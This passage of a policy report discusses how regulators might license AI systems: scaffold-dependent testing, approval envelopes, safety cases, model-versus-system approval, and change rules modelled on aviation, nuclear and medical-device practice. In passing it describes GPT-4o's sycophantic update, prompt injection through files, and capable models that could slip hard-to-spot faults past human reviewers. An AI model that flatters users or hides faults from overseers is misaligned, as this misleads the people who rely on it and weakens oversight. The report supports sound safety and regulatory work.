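A regulator using OpenHands would conclude that Claude was the more capable model, and one using PI would conclude the opposite.

On the harder questions, Opus gained more from elaborate scaffolds than the other models did, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Hu and colleagues found that a complex scaffold helped strong models less than weak ones at fixing bugs, but could help them more at open-ended work such as writing a whole program. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven scaffolds and found that the stronger models varied less across scaffolds by one measure, but not when only a perfect result counted.

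A plausible explanation is that new models no longer need a scaffold for things they can do themselves, such as reading a game's map. They can still benefit from memory, better feedback and more time, and may use them better than older models did. These additions matter for the dangerous tasks that concern regulators, such as a long cyberattack, so it would be unwise to assume that scaffolding will become irrelevant.

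Scaffolds may also change more often, because AI agents can now build them. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), several models built working scaffolds. On tasks that reward fast code, Claude Opus 5.5 built the best one, which still scored below the human-built Claude Code. If an assistant can rewrite its own scaffold, an approval of one exact version may not last long.

### 72,000 configurations

Since scaffolding matters, a strict regulator might want to test every configuration. Suppose businesses use one model with 20 system prompts, 30 sets of tools, 10 versions of the scaffold and 12 releases of the safeguards. These numbers are invented but modest for a popular model. The number of combinations is:

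20 × 30 × 10 × 12 = 72,000

Testing 72,000 configurations for 40 hours each would take 2.88 million hours. If staff did the testing, it would take 1,440 people a year. If the tests were automated, running 1,000 at a time would take 120 days, and the developer would probably have changed the safeguards by then. Each new release would add 6,000 configurations and 240,000 hours of testing.

If each part's effect were independent of the others, the regulator could test each option once, which would take at most 72 tests, or 2,880 hours. But Li and colleagues and Gringras both found that a scaffold's effect depends on the model inside it, and prompts, tools and safeguards could easily interact in the same way.

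Software engineers often compromise by choosing tests so that every pair of options appears together at least once. Prompts and tool sets can be paired in 600 ways, so this would take at least 600 tests, or 24,000 hours. These tests would catch a prompt that is dangerous with a particular tool, but they could miss a failure that occurs only with that prompt, that tool and an old version of the safeguards.

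### Approving an envelope

The regulator could instead approve an envelope, which is a set of limits within which the business may change the system freely. For the payroll assistant, it might look like this:

| Subject | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The code repository and a test computer only | The assistant has no access keys for anything else |
| Permissions | It may propose changes but not install them | The repository requires an employee's approval |
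| Users | 12 named engineers | Company login |
| Budget | 10 million tokens per task | The scaffold stops the run |
| Memory | Notes last until the task ends | The scaffold deletes them |

The business could rewrite its prompt or update its scaffold without asking the regulator, as long as the limits still worked. As with the worst-case rule for weights, the regulator should approve the envelope only if its riskiest configuration is acceptable. The regulator can test only some configurations, so it needs a reason to believe the rest are as safe.

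The best reason to include access limits in the approval is that they make the harm impossible. An assistant that cannot reach the bank cannot transfer money, whatever its prompt or scaffold. The regulator then needs to test the barrier rather than thousands of configurations. When the harm is dangerous information in a single reply, the approval still depends on the weights and safeguards.

For risks that the limits reduce but do not eliminate, testers can start with the most permissive configuration, which has every allowed tool and the largest budget. If that is safe, more restricted versions often will be too, but not always. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. Testers therefore have to try some smaller configurations too. They also need a sealed network,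 as AISI's incident showed.

Evaluators should test a model at several run-time computing budgets and report how the results change, rather than give a single score. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computing no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. If results are still improving at the largest budget tested, the approval should not allow a larger one. The limit also has to count repeated attempts, or a user could get around it by starting again.

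Random sampling can help with ordinary errors. Testing 300 random configurations would take 12,000 hours and, as with classifiers, finding no failures would suggest a failure rate below about 1%. But 1% of 72,000 configurations is still 720, and an attacker would deliberately search for one of them. Each test also has to check for the specific failures that matter, because configurations with similar average scores can behave differently. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without improving its overall score.

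A regulator could also ask testers to predict the results for untested configurations and then check the predictions. Such predictions have had mixed success so far. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which predictions of exact scores got worse when the scaffold changed, although the ranking of the models remained stable. In tests by Li and colleagues, however, the ranking changed with the scaffold. AISI is still developing ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. For now, regulators should accept predictions only for configurations close to those already tested.

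METR used this kind of reasoning when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It relied partly on its earlier finding that small improvements on models like GPT-5 were unlikely to enable two severe risks, automated AI research and uncontrolled self-copying. METR judged the new model to be a small improvement because its design, its training incentives and what it could access had not changed in ways critical to risk. METR also measured the new model and estimated that it could complete tasks of about 2 hours and 42 minutes half the time. An AI regulator could likewise ask for both a reasoned comparison and a new measurement.

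### Writing the envelope down as a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British law has required one for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator writes the case, and the regulator looks for gaps in it.

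This format suits an envelope because it connects each limit to the harm it is supposed to prevent. The business running the payroll assistant might begin with one main claim, that the assistant will not move money or reveal salaries to outsiders when the 12 engineers use it within the limits. It would then support that claim with narrower ones:

- **The assistant cannot reach the bank.** The evidence is a list of its access keys and a test in which the bank's system rejects its requests.
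- **The assistant cannot send data out of the company.** The evidence is the network settings and a set of attacks, including instructions to the assistant hidden in a file it reads.
- **An employee will catch a harmful change to the code before it runs.** The evidence is a trial in which testers plant faults in the assistant's proposals and count how many the engineers find.

The first claim holds for any model and any scaffold, so the business could change both without weakening it. The second holds only while the network settings stay the same, and it would fail if someone gave the assistant an email account. The third is the weakest, because a more capable model could write faults that are harder to spot, and engineers who have approved a hundred good changes may stop reading carefully. The regulator might accept the first two claims after a short inspection and spend most of its time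 on the third.

The case would also have to say that it does not cover whether the assistant's code is correct, or whether an engineer could use the assistant to write malicious software for use elsewhere. A regulator concerned about such misuse would need a separate claim supported by tests of the weights and safeguards.

A persuasive safety case can still miss a hazard, particularly because the applicant writes it. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that developers have little incentive to build the strongest possible attack using their own model, since they might then have to admit that they cannot prevent its misuse. They recommended that outsiders lead this testing. Before approving the envelope, a regulator could similarly give independent testers access to the system and ask them to try to disprove each claim in the safety case.

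## Can the model and the system be approved separately?

If a thousand businesses build products on one model, approving each whole system would mean testing the same weights a thousand times. A regulator could instead approve the model once, then check only what each product adds. Aviation has worked this way for decades. Engines and propellers have their own type certificates, and an aircraft maker that buys a certificated engine must still show that the engine is safe in that particular aircraft.

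### How an engine gets onto an aircraft

An engine maker can't know every aircraft its engine will power. Pratt & Whitney's JT9D flew on the Boeing 747, the 767 and some versions of the DC-10. The FAA therefore tests an engine by itself, under Part 33 of its rules, and requires the maker to write instructions for whoever installs it. The core of the rule, reproduced in Pilotfriend's *Sec. 33.5*, requires the instructions to show where and how the engine attaches to the aircraft, the maximum load on the attachment points, the connections for pipes, wires and ducts, and the overall dimensions. The instructions also explain how to operate the engine.

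The current rule adds any assumptions in the engine's safety analysis about things the engine maker doesn't control, such as warning devices and maintenance checks. If the analysis depends on a working overheat warning in the cockpit, the aircraft maker has to provide one.

Under Part 25, an airliner's maker must use an engine that has a type certificate and install it according to the engine maker's instructions. It must also show that no single failure in the installation, and no probable combination of failures, will endanger the aircraft. The FAA looks at matters that arise only once the engine is on the wing, such as the fuel supply, fire protection and what a broken engine could damage nearby. It doesn't make the aircraft maker repeat the engine's endurance tests. Propellers go through the same process under Part 35.

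In general terms, the division works like this:

- The component maker shows that if a set of assumptions *A* holds, the component provides a guarantee *G*.
- The integrator, meaning the company that builds the product around the component, shows that *A* holds in its product.
- The integrator also shows that *G*, together with everything else in the product, makes the whole safe.

An integrator can satisfy every assumption behind a component's approval and still build something dangerous. The engines on the 737 MAX had a valid type certificate and worked as promised. But they were larger than the engines on earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software to push the nose back down, but it relied on a single sensor. Two aircraft crashed after their sensors gave false readings, killing 346 people. Testing the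 engine alone could not have revealed the fault, because it was in how the parts were combined.

### A component standard for machine learning

Two aviation standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have been applying this approach to AI. Their joint committee, founded in 2019, drafted one standard with two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's list of the working group's documents shows supporting information for the standard due a year later.

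The draft attaches assurance to a "machine learning constituent", a bounded group of software or hardware that contains at least one trained model, along with whatever prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The constituent therefore includes more than the model's weights but is only part of an aircraft system. Engineers also define its operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work.

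*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework* (2026) applies its method to a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress the data behind its advice to pilots. It defines the system's operating domain in finer detail than earlier work on the same use did. This detail is feasible because the system deals with a small number of physical quantities, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both. Engineers can give each quantity a range and test throughout it, which they could not do for what people type into a chatbot.

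### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts separate duties on models and systems. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* explains that a model is an essential component of an AI system, but becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. According to European Commission guidance, AI agents usually come under both sets of rules because they typically contain a general-purpose model and have an interface.

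Only the system layer involves anything like a certificate. A company can sell a general-purpose model without prior approval, although providers have had duties such as documentation since August 2025. High-risk systems, including those that sort job applicants or emergency patients, need a conformity assessment. Depending on the product, the provider carries out the assessment itself or uses an independent body.

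Documentation connects the layers. Article 53 of the Act, in the text carried by Better Regulation, requires model providers to give integrators a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of this documentation, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policies, the release date, the number of parameters, the formats of inputs and outputs, and information about the training data.

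Compared with an engine manual, this list is mostly description. Its closest equivalent to a load limit is the maximum size of inputs and outputs. The list doesn't specifically include error rates or a date when the provider will retire the model.

The EU strengthened the connection in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended Article 25, which covers companies that supply parts of high-risk systems. The supplier and the integrator must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. The amended article explicitly names suppliers of an "AI model", and regulators will be able to fine companies that break it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

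A business can also become responsible for a system it didn't build. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one counts as its provider. The original provider then has to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. But it can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore be enough to leave the new provider without the information it most needs.

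None of this applies yet. The same amendment postponed most rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25, to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### Filing and registration in China

China's scheme comes closer to approving both the model and the system. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) covers generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. According to a guide from the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people needs a security assessment and a filing, which the provincial office passes up to the national regulator. A business that offers such a service by directly calling a model that has already been assessed and filed needs only a registration.

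Local offices handle registrations themselves. Companies had completed 796 filings and 481 registrations by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, from AppInChina, a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market, counts 598 registrations by the end of June. The second layer is growing quickly, as one would expect if many businesses build on a limited number of models.

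The lighter procedure makes sense if the main danger is the text a model produces, since most of that risk is already present in the filed model. It makes less sense for an application that gives the model new powers. A model that passed a review of its answers could still do harm when a business connects it to medical records or bank accounts, and those connections would get only the lighter check.

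### A triage agent on another company's model

Suppose a company builds an agent for hospital emergency departments on a model that it rents from a developer. The agent reads a patient's description of their symptoms, looks up their medical record and proposes how urgently they need care. A nurse confirms or changes the rating. Under a two-layer license, the approvals might look like this:

| | Model approval | System approval |
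|---|---|---|
| Holder | The developer | The company that built the agent |
| Artifact | One set of weights and the developer's safeguards | That model version with the agent's prompt, record connection and nurses' screen |
| Main tests | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, resistance to jailbreaks | Urgency ratings compared with those of experienced nurses |
| Limits | Approved customers, classifiers always on | Adult patients, a nurse confirms each rating, no changes to records |
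| Assumptions about others | The integrator controls access and reports serious failures | The developer keeps this version unchanged and discloses known faults |
| Outside its scope | Medical accuracy | The severe misuse risks already tested in the model |

The integrator doesn't have to pay to test whether the model could help make a weapon, a test the integrator probably couldn't run competently anyway. It still has to test medical accuracy, because the developer's score on a medical benchmark shows that the model is worth trying, but not how it performs with this hospital's patients, records and screen.

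Suppose the agent gives a low rating to a woman whose heart attack causes nausea and jaw pain rather than chest pain, and she waits three hours. If the developer knew the model missed such cases and didn't disclose it, the developer broke its side of the arrangement. If it disclosed the weakness and the integrator never tested for it, the integrator is at fault. The cause could also be a connection that fetched another patient's record, or a hospital so short of staff that nurses confirmed ratings without seeing anyone. The system approval should require logs of the model version, the information it received and what the nurse saw, because an investigator can't tell these causes apart without them.

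EU law would make the integrator the provider of the agent and give the hospital separate duties as its user. Emergency triage is on the Annex III list, and the agent may also be a medical device. Under the July amendment, a system in both groups follows the medical device procedure. The amendment sets no separate starting date for these systems, so a cautious company would prepare for the earlier of the two groups' dates. The EU's AI Office would supervise the model, and national authorities would supervise the agent. This division would apply even if one company had made both, because the amendment excludes medical devices from the AI Office's authority over systems built by the model's own developer. In China, an agent that only hospital staff used might need neither filing nor registration, since the 2023 rules exempt organizations that don't offer generative AI to the public.

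### When the developer retires the model

Under US rules (GPO, 2012), an engine maker must prepare instructions for keeping the engine airworthy. It must complete them by the time the first aircraft with that engine is delivered or receives its standard airworthiness certificate, whichever is later. An airline can keep using an engine after the factory stops making it, whereas a developer can switch off a model it rents out.

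If that happens, the system approval refers to a model that no longer runs. The successor may have its own model approval and score better on every public test, but the evidence about urgency ratings came from the old version. If the integrator needs five months to repeat its trials and the developer gives two months' notice, the hospital has to work without the agent for three months or use an untested one. A hospital that has since cut its triage staff may find neither option safe.

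*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) notes that suppliers may know about coming updates or new risks that the integrator does not. A regulator could make a minimum support period part of the model approval, requiring the developer to keep the approved version running for, say, a year after announcing its retirement, or to let a trusted host run it for customers with safety-critical uses. The developer should be able to withdraw a version sooner if it finds a serious danger, so the integrator's approval should also include a plan for working without the agent.

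Keeping old versions takes money and computing power, so a developer might refuse to serve hospitals at all. Schnurr raised a similar concern that suppliers might withhold their products from high-risk uses if the EU's information duties seem excessive or unclear. Offering a smaller set of long-supported versions at a higher price would be a reasonable compromise.

### Assumptions nobody can list

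Two-layer approval works well for engines partly because an engine connects to the aircraft at a limited number of points. Engineers can measure the load on a mounting or the temperature of the incoming air. A language model receives its instructions, the patient's words and the contents of a record through the same channel, as text. A developer could specify the maximum length of the text and the languages the model supports, but not every combination of words that might lead to a bad answer.

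Developers can still make a few promises that apply across products. A model that lacks some dangerous knowledge will lack it in most products, and a classifier on the developer's servers will check requests from every customer. Promises about quality transfer much less well, because accuracy depends on the cases the model is used for. If a developer reports that its model is right 95% of the time on medical questions, and a hospital's share of elderly patients is twice that in the test, the figure may be wrong for that hospital even though the developer measured it honestly.

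### Harm from parts that each passed

Suppose the agent underrates 1% of patients who need urgent care, and that nurses working independently would notice 95% of those errors. The combined rate of missed cases would be:

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

Suppose an AI agent misses 100 of every 10,000 urgent patients, and nurses catch 95 of those errors. Together they miss 5 patients. But nurses who see a confident rating on the screen may check less closely. If they catch only half of the errors, the agent and nurses together miss 50. The agent and the nurses could each have passed a separate test, and only a trial with real nurses using the real screen would reveal the difference.

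Products that combine several agents add further interactions. Schnurr gives the example of a financial adviser made of separate agents for data analysis, trading, execution and risk, each with its own model, and warns that their interaction may produce new behavior. Even if each model had a license, the regulator would know little about how the four behaved together. As noted earlier, Gringras found that the same scaffold made Claude more sycophantic and Llama less so, which also suggests that testing the parts separately is not enough. System approval therefore has to include tests of the finished product, however good the evidence about its parts.

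### Responsibility between the companies

Dividing the approval also lets each company blame another. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from as many as three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, the company replied that its algorithm and its database were separate components and that the algorithm was neutral. Clearview continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The outcomes differed mainly because privacy laws differ, but almost any company could use the same defense under a license that treated the parts separately.

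The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, addresses this question directly in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers the risk that a frontier model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. It excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

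The exclusion is fair in simple cases. If a fault in a power station's control software causes a blackout, the developer of a model that merely summarized the alarms shouldn't have to answer for it. The exclusion also changes little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. But the bill doesn't define "materially contribute", and with agents, people will often dispute whether the model did. Suppose a model tells a tool to shut one pump at a chemical plant, and a bug in the tool shuts all of them. The developer can blame the bug, and the tool's supplier can respond that the model gave the order. The company that combined them would probably have no safety duties under the bill, which regulates AI companies only if they train frontier models. The bill wouldn't cover the triage agent either, since its errors harm patients one at a time.

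Researchers and practitioners mostly agree that the gap should be filled by assigning responsibility according to control. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a law article, divides duties among model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and the organizations that use the product, based on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The founder of Drupal, website-building software, proposes a simpler division in *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es. Model developers would answer for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of the files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse.

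It is easy to say who controls permissions but harder to say who controls an error like the missed heart attack, because the developer controls the weights, the integrator the screen and the hospital the staffing. The parties may not even know about each other. Schnurr points out that an integrator that buys an agent from an intermediary may have no contract with the model's developer, and that a search engine may not know a high-risk system is calling it. Schnurr proposes passing information along the existing chain of contracts, with each supplier asking its own suppliers for what the integrator needs. The duty in Article 25 would apply only to companies with a direct contract about the high-risk system, and suppliers could exclude high-risk uses in their terms unless they had knowingly accepted them.

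The chain is more practical than asking a hospital supplier to negotiate with every search engine. But Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 specifies little about what suppliers further up the chain owe each other, so a developer two contracts away might disclose nothing. (Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from narrower duties, are among the companies that supported the paper's series.) Open-weight models widen this gap. The Act exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models, from the written agreement, and it is unclear how a developer would make an agreement with someone who downloaded the file.

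A licensing law could close much of this gap by requiring the integrator, when it applies for system approval, to list every assumption in the approvals of the model and any other licensed parts. For each assumption, the integrator would name the company responsible and provide evidence that the assumption holds. If no one accepted responsibility for an assumption, or a supplier refused to provide the evidence, the regulator would not approve the system. If the evidence contained trade secrets, the supplier could show it to the regulator or a trusted third party instead of the integrator, as Schnurr also suggests. An integrator that couldn't get answers from one developer would then have a strong reason to choose another.

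## Which changes should need a new approval?

A hospital's triage agent can become a different product within a month of its model and system being approved. The developer may have loosened a classifier, the integrator may have rewritten the prompt, and the supplier of the patient records may have added a search tool. Requiring a new approval for every such change would leave the agent awaiting approval most of the time, but without any new approvals, the original one would soon describe a product that no hospital was using. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices all let companies make some changes without a new approval, but they differ in how they decide which ones.

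### Minor changes, major changes and new aircraft

The FAA classifies changes to a type design as minor or major. Under eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major.

A manufacturer can make minor changes under a method that the FAA has accepted, without first sending the agency data. For a major change, it must submit data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules, and certify this in writing. If Boeing installs a heavier galley, for example, it must also check the floor underneath. Approval of a major change to an engine covers only the configuration that the applicant changed, unless the applicant shows that the change is compatible with other configurations.

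The FAA also classifies changes by their effect on noise, emissions and fuel efficiency. A new part may count as an "acoustical change" because it could make the aircraft louder, even if it doesn't affect safety. An AI regulator could also assess each type of risk separately, since a change to a hiring assistant might not affect its hacking ability but greatly affect its bias.

A manufacturer needs a new type certificate, rather than an amendment, if the FAA finds that a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that it requires "a substantially complete investigation" of compliance, which means checking nearly everything again (eCFR, *Changes requiring a new type certificate*).

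Manufacturers have good reason to avoid needing a new certificate, because an amended one can let them keep following older safety rules. In 1997 the FAA described how a series of permitted amendments could produce an aircraft substantially different from the original. Fewer manufacturers were submitting completely new designs, and more were changing existing ones, so the FAA (2000) tightened its rules.

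A changed aircraft must now generally meet the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies for the change. It can meet older rules if the change is not "significant", if the change does not affect the part in question, or if the newer rule would be impractical or add little safety. When the FAA judges whether a change is significant, it must consider the change together with all relevant earlier ones. The FAA's guidance on these rules, *AC 21 101 1B* (2022), has a section on the cumulative effects of successive changes. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold.

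AI would need a similar rule. Suppose a regulator approved a model in January and the developer changed it in October. The regulator could reasonably apply the tests in force in January to a small change, but should apply October's tests to a significant one. Otherwise, developers could avoid better tests indefinitely by updating old models.

### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967. Boeing applied in 2012 to add the MAX to the same type certificate, and the FAA approved the amendment in March 2017. The MAX therefore did not have to meet every current rule. For instance, the FAA let Boeing keep an older system of cockpit alerts after the company argued that fully complying with the newer rule would be impractical.

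Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the differences small. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020, the company wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed it.

In Boeing's first design, the software that pushed the nose down, called MCAS, worked only in unusual high-speed maneuvers, required readings from two kinds of sensor, and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then revealed a handling problem at low speeds. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds, let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and dropped the need for the second kind of sensor. One faulty sensor could then trigger the software repeatedly.

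The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing this expansion. FAA flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements said they did not. A Boeing pilot asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a faulty MCAS activation. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but did not simulate a failed sensor, which set off several other warnings at once in the real accidents. The House committee reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October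 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

The FAA asked a panel of American and foreign experts, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The panel concluded that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted, and recommended assessing every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to reconsider its rules for changed products. In August 2026 the rules still required applicants to show compliance for "the change and areas affected by the change".

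An AI regulator could review the whole system whenever one part gains more authority. If a payroll assistant that used to draft bank transfers starts sending them, the weights, prompt and classifiers may all stay the same, but a mistake now costs money. The regulator should also track changes made during the review. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, gained authority a year before the FAA approved the plane, so a rule about changes after approval would not have covered that change.

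### Eight criteria for a nuclear plant

A nuclear plant's operator decides for itself whether a change needs permission, but it has to record its reasoning. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator can make a change without a license amendment only if the technical specifications stay the same and none of eight criteria applies. The table pairs each criterion with a hypothetical change to the payroll assistant.

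| The change would | Similar change to the payroll assistant |
|---|---|
| Make an accident in the safety analysis more than minimally more frequent | A new prompt leads it to propose faulty code more often |
| Make important safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction | A cheaper classifier crashes more often when traffic is heavy |
| Make the consequences of an analyzed accident more than minimally worse | A leak could expose every salary instead of one department's |
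| Make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse | No employee checks the code if the classifier fails |
| Create the possibility of a different type of accident | It gains access to the company's bank |
| Create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | A failed classifier lets requests through instead of blocking them |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | The business raises the approved limit of 10 million tokens per task |
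| Depart from the method of evaluation in the safety analysis | The developer replaces an agreed safety test with another one |

The operator must explain in writing why each change it made without an amendment did not need one, and must send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. That interval would be far too long for AI, since a developer might replace its model several times in two years, but monthly reports would be practical.

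The criterion about methods would be especially useful for AI. NRC staff concluded in the 1990s that an operator judging a change to its plant had to use the same valid method to analyze the plant before and after the change. AI developers often release a new model with scores on new or revised benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model or the test. A regulator should require them to run the old and new models on the same test with the same scaffold and computing budget.

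The current criteria come from the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which the agency wrote after operators had applied earlier criteria inconsistently. The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would loosen them in two ways. Operators could use calculated risks, such as the yearly probability of core damage, to show that a change makes accidents or malfunctions only minimally more likely. They could also adopt new methods of analysis without prior approval if they followed an NRC-approved program for checking them. For some advanced reactors, the NRC (2026) had already accepted a risk-based alternative to the eight criteria in June.

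AI regulators would find it hard to base these decisions on calculated risks, as nuclear regulators do. Nuclear engineers can estimate the probability of core damage from decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable data on how often a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack. Approving a developer's process for testing its own changes is more realistic, but it requires more trust in the developer. The 737 MAX shows how dangerous that trust can be when the regulator does not hear about a change.

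### How small changes add up

Even "minimal" increases can accumulate. Under the NRC's rule, the safety analysis counts as already updated with the operator's earlier changes, so the operator compares each new change with the plant as it now is, not with the plant the NRC first licensed. Industry guidance that the NRC endorses treats an increase in the radiation dose from an accident as minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the remaining margin below the limit. The share of the original margin left after *n* such changes is:

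0.9^*n*

After ten changes, about 35% is left. The limit itself still holds, because each step takes a share of a shrinking margin.

An AI approval might limit how much each update can change a model without limiting the total change. If a regulator allowed any update that raised the rate of harmful answers by no more than half a percentage point over the previous version, a model that started at 1% could reach 6% after ten updates. Testers might also miss the individual increases, because reliably detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% would take roughly 7,700 requests to each version. The regulator should therefore compare every update with the version it approved, as well as with the previous version.

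### Approving changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, can approve a range of future changes to a device when it approves the device itself. Normally a manufacturer needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which developers regularly retrain on new data. In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to accept a "predetermined change control plan" for future changes, and the agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

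In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, provided it follows the agreed procedure.

For example, the plan for software that looks for strokes on brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. Each new version would have to find at least as many strokes as the approved one, without raising more false alarms, on scans never used for training. If a version failed, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. The manufacturer also could not use the plan to make the software look for tumors, because that would be a new intended use.

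This approach would best suit the parts of an AI product that perform a narrow task. A developer could get advance approval to retrain its classifiers, compress the weights to 8 bits or shorten the system prompt, with a required test for each change. The plan would be much harder to write for a general assistant, because nobody can list or test everything it does.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

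On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company had already updated the model's personality and helpfulness several times since launching it a year earlier. Users soon noticed that the new version was excessively flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI later wrote that it had also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On April 28, the company began to restore the previous version.

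According to OpenAI's May 2 account, the update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

The update went through OpenAI's usual checks. It did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions. The company later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the test results looked good, and to announce even subtle updates.

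A change plan that listed only OpenAI's existing tests would have allowed this update. A rule based on the artifact would have required a new approval, because the weights had changed even though the product was still called GPT-4o. It would also have required one for the earlier updates, including any harmless ones. A sensible compromise would be to release updates to a small share of users first, track complaints as well as test scores, and let expert testers demand a fuller review.

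OpenAI's recovery also suggests that a developer should be free to restore an approved version at any time without a new approval, as long as the tools and safeguards around it still match the original approval. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which took effect quickly, and fully returning to the old weights took about a day.

### What triggers a new review in AI law

Lawmakers have mostly written rules about which changes to a model require a report, rather than which require a new approval. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills, EU rules and voluntary commitments, found broad agreement that developers should assess risks and publish safety frameworks, but disagreement on key definitions and scope. The rules for changes vary as widely as those definitions do.

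California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough. Two companies could therefore make the same change and only one would have to report it.

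The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, has a similar reporting duty but defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. The definition is partly circular, because a developer has to judge whether a change needs a risk assessment before it knows whether the change counts as substantial. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write more detailed criteria.

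The bill is also inconsistent about retraining. Its definition of a frontier model includes the phrase "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which suggests that fine-tuning is a kind of substantial modification. But the bill's formal definition of substantial modification covers only changes in how a model is deployed. A developer that fine-tunes its own model and offers it to the same customers has arguably made no such change.

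For the largest developers, the bill adds a safeguard that does not depend on this definition. The independent organization that assesses the developer must report within seven days if it determines that new information, new abilities or material changes to a model have invalidated an earlier favorable finding. The government could also order an extra assessment at any time. Under this approach, the GPT-4o update could have prompted a new report only if it had affected catastrophic risk, which seems unlikely.

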